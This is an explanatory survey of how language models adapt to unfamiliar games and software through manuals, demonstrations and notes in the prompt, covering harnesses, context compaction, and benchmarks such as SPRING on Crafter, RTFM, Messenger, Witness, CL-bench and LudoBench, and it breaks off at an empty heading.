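# Adapting language models to unfamiliar environments with manuals and demonstrations in the prompt

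## What it means to adapt a language model through its prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and on its context, which is all the input available to it when it produces its next output. Adapting a model through its prompt means adding new material to the context, such as the rulebook of a game or a recording of someone playing it well, without changing the weights. Researchers call the resulting change in behaviour in-context learning.

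In-context learning is best known from the narrow case in which the prompt holds a few worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, and the model continues the pattern. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for a wider definition that includes any use of earlier material in a sequence to improve later predictions or decisions. Under that definition, a model also learns in context when it follows written instructions or imitates recorded play.

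### The loop and the policy

An environment is an interactive task, such as a game, simulator or website, that returns an observation after each action. A language model cannot act in one by itself because it answers one prompt and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It needs a harness, which is the software that builds its prompts, passes on its actions and manages its memory.

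*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), a set of 70 text games with hidden rules, uses a very simple harness. The harness first sends the model a task description and the game's opening state. On each turn, the model picks one legal action, the game applies it, and the harness appends the new state to the conversation. This continues until the game ends. The record of observations and actions from one episode is called a trajectory.

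The whole arrangement fits in one expression:

π(action | manual, demonstrations, history)

π is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action given what the player has seen so far. The vertical bar means "given". Papers usually write π with a subscript θ for the weights. The weights don't change during play, so any improvement has to come from what is to the right of the bar.

The manual is text that states the rules, controls and goals. The 2023 system SPRING, for instance, played a survival game with the text of the game's research paper in its prompt. A strategy guide explains how to play well, though one document often contains both. Demonstrations are trajectories by a competent player, taken from other episodes. The setting is zero-shot with no demonstrations in the context, few-shot with a handful, and many-shot with dozens to hundreds. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues,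 2025) used up to 512 full episodes. The history holds the observations and actions of the current episode. It grows with every move, while the manual and the demonstrations normally stay fixed. If the harness saves notes from earlier episodes, the model conditions on those as well.

### One small game, four prompts

Suppose someone invents a game and shows the player this screen:

```
#######
#A...k#
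#..x..#
#B..@.#
#######
```

The `@` is the player, `k` is a key, `A` and `B` are doors, and `x` is a pit. Actions 1, 2, 3 and 4 move the player up, down, left and right. The key opens only the door in the row where the key started, and opening that door wins the game. Trying the key in the other door or stepping into the pit loses the game. The designer can move the key and the player between episodes without changing these rules.

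| Version | What the prompt adds to the screen | What the player still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| No help | "Choose 1, 2, 3 or 4. Try to win." | The meaning of every symbol and action, and the goal |
| Manual | The rules in the paragraph above | A route |
| Demonstration | A win on another layout, with the key in the bottom right corner: the expert steps down onto the key, then goes left four times into `B` | What `x` does, what actions 1 and 4 do, and why `B` was the right door |
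| Notes | "Attempt 1: stepped on `x`, lost. Attempt 2: took key to `B`, lost. `B` is a trap, use `A`." | Whether `A` is right on any other layout |

With the manual, the game becomes a planning problem, and the sequence 4, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 solves it. Once the player lifts the key, however, the screen no longer shows which row it came from, and only the history contains that information. A strategy guide could warn the player to note the row before taking the key, but a manual can be complete and correct without mentioning this.

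The demonstration fits two rules equally well. Either `B` is always the right door, or the right door is the one in the key's row. In the current layout the two rules point to different doors, and a player who copies the expert loses. A second demonstration with the key in the top row would show which rule is right. More demonstrations would probably never show what `x` does, because a competent player has no reason to step on it.

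The notes contain evidence of failure, which expert play lacks, but also the false conclusion that `B` is a trap. Following their advice wins here but fails if the key moves to the bottom row. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observed a similar error in *Learn2Play Bench*, a set of invented text games. After one combination failed in a gem-making game, an agent wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

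Notes can also hold facts about one instance of a game, such as where an object is. *Beyond Manuals and Tasks* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats these facts as a separate kind of help, because neither a general manual nor a demonstration from another instance can supply them.

### What stays in the context

This kind of adaptation depends on the text still being in the context when the model needs it. A long episode can exceed the maximum context length, so a harness may drop the oldest messages or use compaction, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes as summarising a nearly full context and starting a new one from the summary.

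The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The model scored 13.3% with a harness that discarded its private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest messages. With the same weights, it scored 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of cutting off messages, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On a different set of the games, a later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, a point that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes about agents in general.

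Compaction can drop instructions that appear only in the prompt, including a manual. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed coding agents whose opening prompt contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. The agents could recover their own work by re-reading files, but the rules existed only in the prompt. In the key game, an agent left with only an accurate summary such as "carrying the key, heading left" would lose half the time. The obvious precaution is for the harness to paste the manual back in after each compaction.

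### Changing the weights instead

Fine-tuning takes data from a task, for example a thousand recorded wins in the key game, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more probable. Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The model plays, each episode gets a score, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the actions that scored better more probable. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses θ for the model's original weights. Fine-tuning turns θ into new weights, θ_task, while in-context learning keeps θ and supplies different context. After either kind of training, the model can play with an empty prompt, but a model that learned the key game from its context loses what it learned once someone clears that context.

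*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) compares keeping experience in the context with storing it in the model's weights. Experience in the context can be used on the next task, but it competes for limited room and adds computation. Experience stored in the weights takes up no room in the context, but updating the weights takes substantial resources, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

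They also measured both routes on the same tasks. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks in four environments (a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database), and the researchers scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. Without adaptation it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its own earlier attempts in the context raised that to 49.4% under the best replay policy, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the context, at least for this one model. However, with old attempts in its context, the agent often skipped inspecting the current task, and reinforcement learning partly restored the habit of inspecting it.

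Adapting a model through its prompt leaves its weights fixed during play, but it still depends on the reading skill those weights acquired in training. A model can use a manual only because its training contained many sequences in which earlier text helped to predict later text. Lampinen and colleagues attribute in-context learning to such sequences.

### Three senses of "unfamiliar"

In the mildest sense, an unfamiliar environment is a new instance of a known game, where the rules are the same but a key, for example, is in a different place. Li and colleagues built half of their 20 games this way, with characters, objects or layouts that change between episodes.

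An environment is unfamiliar in a stronger sense when it is a known kind of game with new rules. For example, the key might open the door in the other row, or the pit might be a shortcut. The player's past experience with keys and pits is then misleading. In one of Li and colleagues' games, stealing a coworker's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not.

In the strongest sense, an unfamiliar game is one unlike anything in the model's training, which is much harder to establish. *DiG-bench* comes fairly close. Its creators wrote all 70 games by hand, kept 49 of them private, and used short strings of characters instead of recognisable scenes. Even so, Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models on so many interactive environments that a short new game effectively falls between those already in the training. Outsiders cannot check this without the training data.

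*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, describes a related scale of generalization. At the "local" level, a system handles new cases from a known distribution. At the "broad" level, it handles situations that its developers could not have foreseen, within a category of tasks. At the "extreme" level, it handles tasks that share only abstract features with anything before. Chollet also distinguishes tasks that are new to the system from tasks that are new to its developers. If the developers knew a game well and prepared the system for it, the system's success reflects their foresight as much as its own flexibility, even if it had never encountered the game.

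### Why a score needs a run without help

Suppose a model reads the manual for the key game and wins nine times in ten. It may have used the manual. It may also have seen the game in training. This is called contamination, the presence of a test, or material about it, in the training data. Or the model may have guessed from other games that keys open doors.

It can also be unclear whether a model learns a task from demonstrations or already knew it. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) draws on earlier work that distinguishes task recognition, in which examples let a model identify a task it already knows, from task learning, in which the model learns something absent from its training. Lampinen and colleagues point to cases where models perform accurately even though the answers in the examples are random, which would be very odd if the models were learning from those answers.

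The basic control is to run the same model in the same harness with the same limits, but without the manual or demonstrations. Battleday and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model won 69 of 70 games when given a compact description of each game's dynamics and winning condition, with no strategy in it, and 18 without the description. This result comes from one model and mostly a single run per game, but a gap of 51 games is unlikely to be luck. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning from specially written documents, uses the same control. With the documents removed, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 tasks, so prior knowledge helped very little. The benchmark's designers aimed for this by inventing content, altering real facts or choosing obscure and very recent material, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026).

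Testing agents without the document can show that it contributed less than a high success rate suggests. Cai and colleagues gave agents a document of facts about a particular text-adventure world. With the document, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 95% of the time and GPT-4.1 100%. Without it, the rates were 37% and 93%. The document mostly helped GPT-4.1 finish faster. When the agent had only 50 steps, the document raised its success rate from 33% to 83%. In an example from *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), an agent finished a spreadsheet task in five steps with the relevant manual sections and in seven without them, a difference that success rates alone would miss.

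An average improvement can also hide worse results on some tasks. *TutorialGUI* (2026) reports that procedures and background knowledge taken from software tutorials raised GPT-5.5's mean success from 19.92% to 25.85%. Much of the gain came from one program, and the agent did worse on three others than it did with no tutorial material.

For notes and past attempts, the matching control is an agent that retains nothing between episodes. Li and colleagues ran this control with the model Kimi K3. Its best scores averaged 54.7 on their normalised scale, fairly close to the 63.3 for the same model with its full history. But between early and late episodes, the agent without the history improved by 0.3 points, while the agent with it improved by 16.9.

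A gap between the two runs doesn't show whether the prompt taught the model a rule or only helped it recall something it had already learned. Huang and colleagues propose a sharper test, in which the experimenter changes the evidence that defines the task and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In the key game, the experimenter would edit one sentence of the manual to say that the key opens the door in the opposite row, and change the game accordingly. A player that relies on the manual will now walk to `B`.

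## Playing from a manual

A manual helps a player only if the player can connect the manual's words to the objects on the screen and the available actions. Researchers call this grounding. Large language models start with much of this ability because words like "key" and "door" appear in many situations in their training data. Earlier systems had to learn what the words meant while learning to play.

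### Learning to read by playing

The manual for the strategy game Civilization II, written for human players, advises them to build cities on plains or grassland with a river running through. A program without the manual would have to learn this by founding cities in many kinds of places and comparing the results. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) built a game-playing program that could use such advice.

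Their program used Monte-Carlo search, which tries out moves in simulation before making one. At each step of the game it ran 500 simulations, each 20 steps long, then played the move with the best average score. A neural network guided the simulations. For each possible action, it picked the sentence of the manual that seemed most relevant and labelled each word as describing an action, a situation or neither. It then combined these labels with facts about the position to estimate how good the action was.

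The network started with all its weights at zero and learned only from the scores of the simulated games. If simulations in which settlers irrigated land near a city scored well, the network could learn to associate the irrigate command with the word "irrigate". It helped a little that 135 words in the manual matched the game's own labels. The program relearned everything at each step because keeping what it had learned in earlier steps did not improve its play.

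The program played against the computer player built into Freeciv, a free version of the game. In full-length games, it won 65.4% of the time with the manual, while the best version without text won 31.5%. Branavan and colleagues had published higher win rates in 2011 but later found that a bug had inflated them by crashing the game more often when the program was losing.

In games cut off after 100 steps, the program won 53.7% with the manual, 26.1% without text, and 40.3% in a control experiment that put the manual's words in random order. About half of the improvement therefore came from something other than the manual's advice, perhaps the larger network that processed the text.

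The advice also helped mainly at the start of the game, as one would expect from a manual for beginners. A program that used the manual for only the first 50 steps won 53.3% of games, about as many as one that used it throughout.

### Games that only a reader can win

Civilization II has the same rules in every game, so a program can in principle learn them by playing and ignore the manual. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) prevents this by changing the rules in every episode. Its game, Read to Fight Monsters, takes place on a small grid with two monsters and two items. The player receives a short document and a goal such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest".

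To reach that goal, the player might have to learn from the document that goblins belong to the Order, see that the goblin on the grid is a fire goblin, and then learn that fanatical weapons beat fire. It then has to pick up the fanatical sword and attack the goblin. The other monster and item are decoys. In the next episode, goblins may belong to another team and fanatical weapons may beat poison.

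Zhong and colleagues trained their model, txt2π, by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The model used the text to determine which parts of the grid to emphasise, and vice versa. The full game was too hard to learn directly, so they began with stationary monsters and simple one-to-one rules, then added moving monsters, larger teams and more natural wording in stages. These stages took about 250 million frames of play on the smaller of two grids.

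The test games used combinations of monsters, teams, elements and weapons that never appeared in training. On the simplest version, txt2π won 83% of them, close to its 84% in training. Removing any one of three links between the goal, the document and the grid lowered the win rate to about 50%. These weaker models often attacked the right monster with an item picked up at random, so they had apparently learned to use only part of the document.

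On the full game, txt2π won 65% of training games and 55% of unseen ones. The results differed widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 22 points on the unseen games. Human players could win consistently.

In RTFM, the grid and the document used the same word for a goblin, which made part of the reading easy. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) removed this shared wording in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In their game, Messenger, objects appear as arbitrary symbols, and the manual may call the same object an airplane, a jet or a flying machine. Crowdworkers wrote more than 5,000 descriptions, some with typing errors. The player has to fetch a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. The manual describes which object has which role, and the roles change between games.

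Hanjie and colleagues built a model called EMMA, which represents each object e by a mixture of the sentences in the manual:

x_e = Σᵢ γᵢvᵢ, with γ = softmax(q_e · kᵢ / √d)

Here q_e is a vector the model learns for the object's symbol, and kᵢ and vᵢ are vectors computed from sentence i, all of length d. The dot product measures how well the sentence matches the symbol. Softmax turns these measurements into positive weights γᵢ that add up to 1. If training goes well, most of the weight for a mage's symbol falls on the sentence about the mage. The part of the network that chooses moves then receives the content of that sentence, such as "this is the goal", in place of the symbol.

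EMMA learned from rewards in three stages. The objects stood still in the first stage and moved in the second. The third added decoys that looked like the message and the goal but moved differently, so a chasing mage might be an enemy and a fleeing mage the goal. No object was the goal in both training and test games, and the same held for the message.

EMMA won 85% of the unseen games in each of the first two stages. Hanjie and colleagues also trained txt2π on Messenger, and it won 98% and 94% of the training games in those stages but less than 3% of the unseen ones, because it had memorised which objects had which roles. EMMA won 88% of the first-stage training games, so comparing the models on those games alone would have suggested that txt2π was better at using the manual.

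In the third stage, EMMA won only 10% of the unseen games. A version given the correct match between sentences and objects won 80%, and expert human players won 84%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in matching a phrase such as "rushing away" to movement across several frames.

### Letting a pretrained model do the reading

A model trained on large amounts of text can read a manual without first playing the game. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) used two such models to read the manual and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent to play the game. They tested their method, Read and Reward, on four Atari games.

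The first model searched the game's manual for answers to questions such as "What happens when the player hits a ghost?" The second model used those answers to reply yes or no to questions such as "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" During training, the agent received an extra reward of +5 for touching an object whose answer was "yes" and −5 for touching one whose answer was "no".

The second model sometimes had to combine separate passages. For example, the Skiing manual states that the player loses time by hitting an obstacle and, elsewhere, that the aim is to finish as fast as possible, but it does not directly state that hitting a tree is bad.

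Because this method reduces a manual to one yes-or-no answer per object, much of the text makes no difference. The agents scored the same with the two- or three-page official manuals as with Wikipedia's much shorter descriptions of the games.

The extra rewards raised scores when Wu and colleagues withheld the normal reward until the end of the game. With A2C, a common learning algorithm, the score rose from −23 to −5 in Tennis and from 452 to 580 in Ms. Pac-Man. The effect on Breakout is unclear, because the paper gives both 14 and −4.5 for the same algorithm with the manual, against 2 without it. With the games' usual frequent rewards, the manual sped up training but did not raise the final scores.

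In Read and Reward, the manual still affects play only by changing the agent's weights during training. A few months later, some of the same researchers dropped the training and had a language model choose the moves.

### SPRING: a research paper as the manual

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and water and tries to stay alive. The game has 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. Collecting stone, for example, requires a wooden pickaxe, which requires wood and a crafting table.

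Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), in *SPRING*, used the academic paper that introduced Crafter as a manual. The paper was too long for the language models of the time, so their program first turned its LaTeX source, the code that produces the typeset document, into a set of notes:

1. It split the source into paragraphs.
2. It asked the language model two yes-or-no questions about each paragraph, such as whether the paragraph would help a player succeed. It kept the paragraphs that received at least one yes.
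3. It asked four more questions about each remaining paragraph, to collect useful information, objects to use or avoid, goals with their requirements, and actions with their requirements.
4. It merged the answers to each question and had the model remove duplicates.

These notes stayed in the context for the whole game. With longer contexts, a harness can skip this stage. *TextAtari* (2025), for example, pastes an excerpt from a game's manual straight into the prompt.

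During play, GPT-4 received the screen only as text. An image-matching program produced descriptions such as "tree 2 steps to your east", along with the player's health and inventory. At every step, the harness sent GPT-4 nine fixed questions. The first eight covered the nearby objects and their requirements, whether the last action had succeeded, the most important subtasks, five candidate actions and whether the player could carry them out. The ninth asked for the best executable action.

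The questions formed a directed graph, in which an arrow from one question to another meant that the second depended on the first one's answer. The harness asked each question after those it depended on. For each question, the prompt contained the notes, descriptions of the last two screens and only the answers to the questions it directly depended on. The harness searched the ninth answer for the name of one of Crafter's 17 actions. If it found none, it used "Do", which makes the player interact with whatever is in front of it.

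In one recorded game, the player had an empty inventory, with a tree two steps east and a cow three steps east. GPT-4 made collecting wood the top subtask and chose "Move East". On the next turn, when the player was facing the tree, GPT-4 chose "Do". A long game needed up to 4,500 queries, which could cost $270 at 2023 prices.

### How SPRING compared with trained agents

Crafter's reward is mostly a count of the achievements unlocked in one episode, with small adjustments for health. SPRING averaged 12.3 over five trials. The best reinforcement learning system in the comparison, DreamerV3, averaged 11.7 after a million steps of training, and human experts averaged 14.3. The difference between SPRING and DreamerV3 is small compared with the variation between runs.

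The gap was much larger on Crafter's other measure, the score:

S = exp((1/22) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the player unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives extra weight to rare achievements. Raising sᵢ from 1% to 10% adds about two and a half times as much to the sum as raising it from 50% to 100%. SPRING scored 27.3%, DreamerV3 14.5% and human experts 50.5%.

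The difference fits the information each system had. An agent that explores at random rarely makes a stone pickaxe, because doing so takes many steps in the right order. SPRING had those steps in its notes, and it made stone pickaxes more than ten times as often as the trained agents. The comparison holds only for agents limited to a million training steps, the cap Crafter's designer set for the benchmark.

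Wu and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system, again with five trials each:

| Version | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Complete system with GPT-4 | 12.3 |
| Notes without the crafting-table requirement for the wooden pickaxe | 9.4 |
| Notes on actions and their requirements only | 8.2 |
| No notes from the paper | 0.5 |
| "Let's think step by step", then the final question | 7.3 |
| All nine questions as a plain list | 4.3 |
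| Final question only | 2.4 |
| Complete system with GPT-3.5 | 3.3 |

A player that acts at random gets about 2.1, so GPT-4 did hardly better than chance when it had the full notes but only the final question. The relevant rules were in its context, but it did not reliably apply them when it had to name an action immediately. The plain list of nine questions also did worse than expected. GPT-4 would note early on that it needed a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, then ignore this when choosing an action. Limiting each prompt to the directly relevant answers reduced such lapses.

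The model earned about two thirds of the full reward with the action descriptions alone. The rest of the paper supplied goals and some advice on what was worth doing, so part of the remaining gain came from material closer to a strategy guide than a rulebook.

### Did GPT-4 already know Crafter?

GPT-4 might have learned about the game in training, in which case the paper in the prompt would only have helped it recall that information. Wu and colleagues reply that GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before Crafter's release, but the margin is small because the Crafter paper appeared that same month.

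The version without notes scored 0.5, which is some evidence that GPT-4 did not already know Crafter well. But the notes probably also supplied the names of the actions, because one of the nine questions limits the model to "the list of all actions". Without that list, GPT-4 may have made sensible plans that the harness could not match to a command. Each failed match would have defaulted to "Do", which could explain why this version did worse than a random player.

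The edited notes are more informative. When the researchers deleted the requirement to stand near a crafting table, GPT-4 tried to make a wooden pickaxe without one. Minecraft also requires a crafting table for this, so a player relying on memory of either game should have known to use one. GPT-4's attempt is therefore good evidence that the notes controlled at least some of its behaviour.

None of this shows that GPT-4 learned the game from scratch. In the recorded game, it expected cows to provide leather and suggested using an axe on trees, ideas that probably came from Minecraft, since Crafter has neither leather nor axes. Knowledge of a similar game could have helped GPT-4 understand the notes and fill gaps in them, even if it had never encountered Crafter. The comparison with GPT-3.5 does not show whether such knowledge helped, because GPT-4 could have done better by following the questions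 more closely, knowing more about similar games, or both. Testing for contamination properly requires games that could not have been in the training data.

### What the manual leaves out

The Crafter paper lists the materials for each tool but not the amounts. For the wooden pickaxe, the requirements are a nearby table and "wood in inventory". A player with one piece of wood cannot tell whether it has enough to place a table, make a pickaxe or do both. It has to try, and if the action fails, gather more wood and try again. It has to find out how much stone it needs in the same way.

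This kind of gap is easy to overlook because the text is accurate and seems complete. It matters most when an early tool is needed for many later achievements. In the experiment with the edited notes, one missing fact about the wooden pickaxe affected 11 later achievements and cut the reward by about a quarter. After failing to make a pickaxe, GPT-4 tried to make a wooden sword and eventually worked out that it needed a table. The notes probably still listed a table as a requirement for the sword.

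SPRING was badly suited to learning from such failures. An agent that has to find missing amounts needs to record them, but SPRING's notes never changed, and each prompt described only the last two screens. If SPRING tried to make something with too little wood and then spent ten steps gathering more, the failed attempt was no longer in the context, so it could easily try again too early.

The paper also does not present placing stones as useful. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason SPRING never placed one, although random exploration quickly finds this achievement.

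SPRING led to two follow-ups. SmartPlay (2023) combined Crafter, Messenger and several other games into a benchmark for language models. Networks originally learned to read by training on Messenger, but SmartPlay used it to test models that could already read. AgentKit (2024) turned SPRING's fixed graph of questions into a general toolkit. Each node holds a prompt for one subtask, and the graph can change while the agent is running.

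### What a manual adds for current models

*Witness*, a set of puzzle games from 2026, directly compares play with and without the rules. In each game, the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths count as solutions. When the player submits a wrong path, the game highlights the cells that break a rule, so the player can gradually work out the rules.

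In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule card for each of eight games, listing the controls, mechanics and winning condition. They also wrote a comparison text of the same length, which gave the controls and general advice on testing ideas but no rules. This comparison matters because extra instructions can improve play even if they contain nothing about the particular game.

The score for a solved level is based on the number of actions human players took divided by the number the model takes. This ratio is squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the points for that level. An unsolved level earns nothing, and later levels count for more.

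| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after reinforcement learning | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |

With the rule card, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved every level in all 40 runs. The general advice accounted for only a few points of the improvement. Neither model needed a prepared series of questions like SPRING's to turn the rules into moves, though the harness prompted them for a written analysis at each turn.

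These scores do not show that the models plan as well as people who know the rules. The human players had to discover the rules themselves, and their failed attempts counted as actions. The test of the rule cards also covered only the first five levels of each game, which have small grids and depend less on planning than later levels.

The rule card barely helped the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, just as the Crafter paper barely helped GPT-3.5. Ning and colleagues then trained Qwen on 22 other puzzle games without rule cards, so it had to work out each game's rules by playing. Qwen improved greatly, and the card now raised its score by about 32 points instead of 2. Training on hidden rules had apparently also taught it to use rules it was given.

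Even then, the trained model had trouble with the card. It produced no plan in 57% of its turns, often because its reasoning about the rules left no room for its answer. The harness then made a random move for it.

In some games, the strongest models need a manual less than they did in 2023. SPRING did worse than a random player without notes from the paper, but Claude Opus 5 could often find the rules itself and completed all five levels in 30 of 40 runs without a rule card. The card made it more reliable and saved it many experiments. Four of the eight games use rules from *The Witness*, a puzzle game published in 2016, so the models may also have known some of them. Manuals matter more in other games, such as those in *DiG-bench*, most of which Gemini 3.1 Pro could win only with a description of the rules.

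A manual matters most when the environment gives the player no way to discover the rule. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 160 tasks on computers and simulated robots. Each task has an arbitrary rule about how to reach the goal, such as which letter case to use in a message or what order to stack objects in, and nothing in the environment reveals it. Each task has three versions with different rules, so a fixed habit can be right in at most one.

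When given the rule in writing, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82% of the computer tasks and GPT-6 Astra 76%. When Liu and colleagues withheld the rule from three models, none succeeded more than 8% of the time. Better exploration would not have helped much, because the models could only guess.

Written rules were much less useful on the robot tasks, of which Claude Opus 5.5 completed 26% and GPT-6 Astra 24%. The models usually understood what they had to do. In a separate comparison, GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the same tasks.

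## Why models misapply rules they have read

To turn a written rule into a good move, a model has to find the rule that applies, interpret it correctly, keep track of the game state and choose a good legal action. Failures at different steps can lead to the same bad move, so a low score does not show which step went wrong.

Models make several kinds of mistakes with the board game Kingdomino, even though its rulebook is only four pages long. Players build a kingdom out of dominoes, each showing two squares of terrain. A territory is a connected group of squares with the same terrain, and its score is its number of squares times its number of crowns. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) collects mistakes that models made when answering questions about pictures of the game.

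In one case, a model read the board correctly but misinterpreted the scoring rule. It counted only the squares with crowns and their immediate neighbours, not the whole territory, and answered 11 instead of 17. Another model, while planning two placements in a row, lost track of where it had put the first domino and put the second where it could not go. In a similar puzzle, the model placed its first domino for quick points, which ruled out better positions for the second, and it ended with 25 points when 28 were possible.

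Models often fail to find a rule in longer documents. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the documentation for an invented drone-delivery system. A user wanted to send hazardous goods in gusting wind, using a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini correctly refused, because the documentation contains no such command. But the safe plan it offered instead left out the mandatory airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. Its explanation mentioned a related error code, so it may have found the requirement and then failed to act on it. Even with the full answer available, it can be hard to tell whether a model failed to find a rule or failed to apply it.

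### New knowledge in long documents

The drone task belongs to CL-bench, which tests whether models can use knowledge they first see in the prompt. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, which include rules for invented games, the laws of fictional countries, product manuals and experimental data. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest has 65,000. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. About half of the tasks depend on the answers to earlier ones.

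For each task, the experts also wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 on average. GPT-5.1 checks the answer against each criterion, and the task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks with 17 criteria.

At the benchmark's launch in early 2026, ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Results varied widely with the kind of rule. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, where they mostly had to find a provision and apply it, but most solved under 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems. Tasks that required working out a pattern from data or reasoning about a simulated environment were harder still, and the models solved 11.8% of them on average.

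Dou and colleagues then sorted the failed answers by type of error. One answer could contain several types:

| Type of error | Share of GPT-5.1's failures | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored something in the context | 55.3% | 55–66% |
| Misused something in the context | 61.5% | 60–66% |
| Broke formatting instructions | 35.3% | 33–46% |

Models with higher scores tended to ignore less of the context, while misusing it was about equally common in the failures of all ten models. This suggests that stronger models are better at finding the relevant rule but still often misinterpret it. But the percentages are shares of failed answers, so a stronger model with the same percentage of misuse makes fewer such mistakes in total. Some low scores are also due mostly to formatting errors rather than to misunderstanding the rules.

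Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of tasks it solved only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Its successor, GPT-5.2, solved 18.1%, partly because it more often violated constraints stated in the context.

Later scores for models without extra help are similar. *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved 21.1% of tasks and the newer Kimi K2.5 solved 19.2%. But scores depend heavily on the grader. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports only 3.7% for GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 was also the grader, and attributes this to formatting errors and perhaps stricter grading. Dou and colleagues had found that GPT-5.1's grades matched those of two other graders more than 90% of the time, but when models solve only about a fifth of the tasks, a disagreement of even a few percent can change a score considerably.

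All of these models are also older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which played almost perfectly with the rule cards in *Witness*. The CL-bench scores are therefore a poor guide to how well current models can use a rulebook.

### Board games with and without the rulebook

CL-bench gives models their rules and questions as text. LudoBench, the benchmark that Peper and colleagues built, adds the problem of reading a board from a picture. It has 638 questions about five published games: Kingdomino, Carcassonne, Catan, Res Arcana and Pax Renaissance, whose rulebook runs to 44 pages and about 247 rules. The questions come in three tiers. Nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, did far worse than people who play board games as a hobby:

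| Tier | Example from Kingdomino | Models' average | Hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many crowns are in the picture? | 63% | 97% |
| Rules | How many points does the kingdom score? | 36% | 89% |
| Short-term planning | Which new tile adds the most points? | 8% | 82% |

The models answered every question under three conditions: without a rulebook, with the rulebook's text, and with images of its pages. The text raised every model's overall accuracy, but by less than 7 percentage points. These gains understate how much the rules matter, because overall accuracy includes the perception questions, which do not require any rules. The games are also well known, so the models could already answer some questions from memory.

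Including images of the rulebook's pages helped the GPT models but lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models sometimes matched the board to a similar-looking example in the rulebook and copied that example's answer.

Peper and colleagues also checked separately whether GPT-4o found the relevant rule and whether it then answered correctly. They used 30 rules questions about Pax Renaissance:

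| Rulebook | Found the relevant rule | Correct after finding it | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 1 of 6 | 4 |
| Text | 22 of 30 | 14 of 22 | 16 |
| Page images | 27 of 30 | 15 of 27 | 15 |

The text quadrupled the number of correct answers. With page images, GPT-4o found the relevant rule even more often, but gave no more correct answers. In many of the remaining failures, it identified the rule but misread the board. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better, but the result shows that a clearer rulebook can stop helping once a model finds most of the rules, because its remaining errors have other causes.

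### Simulating a game from its rules

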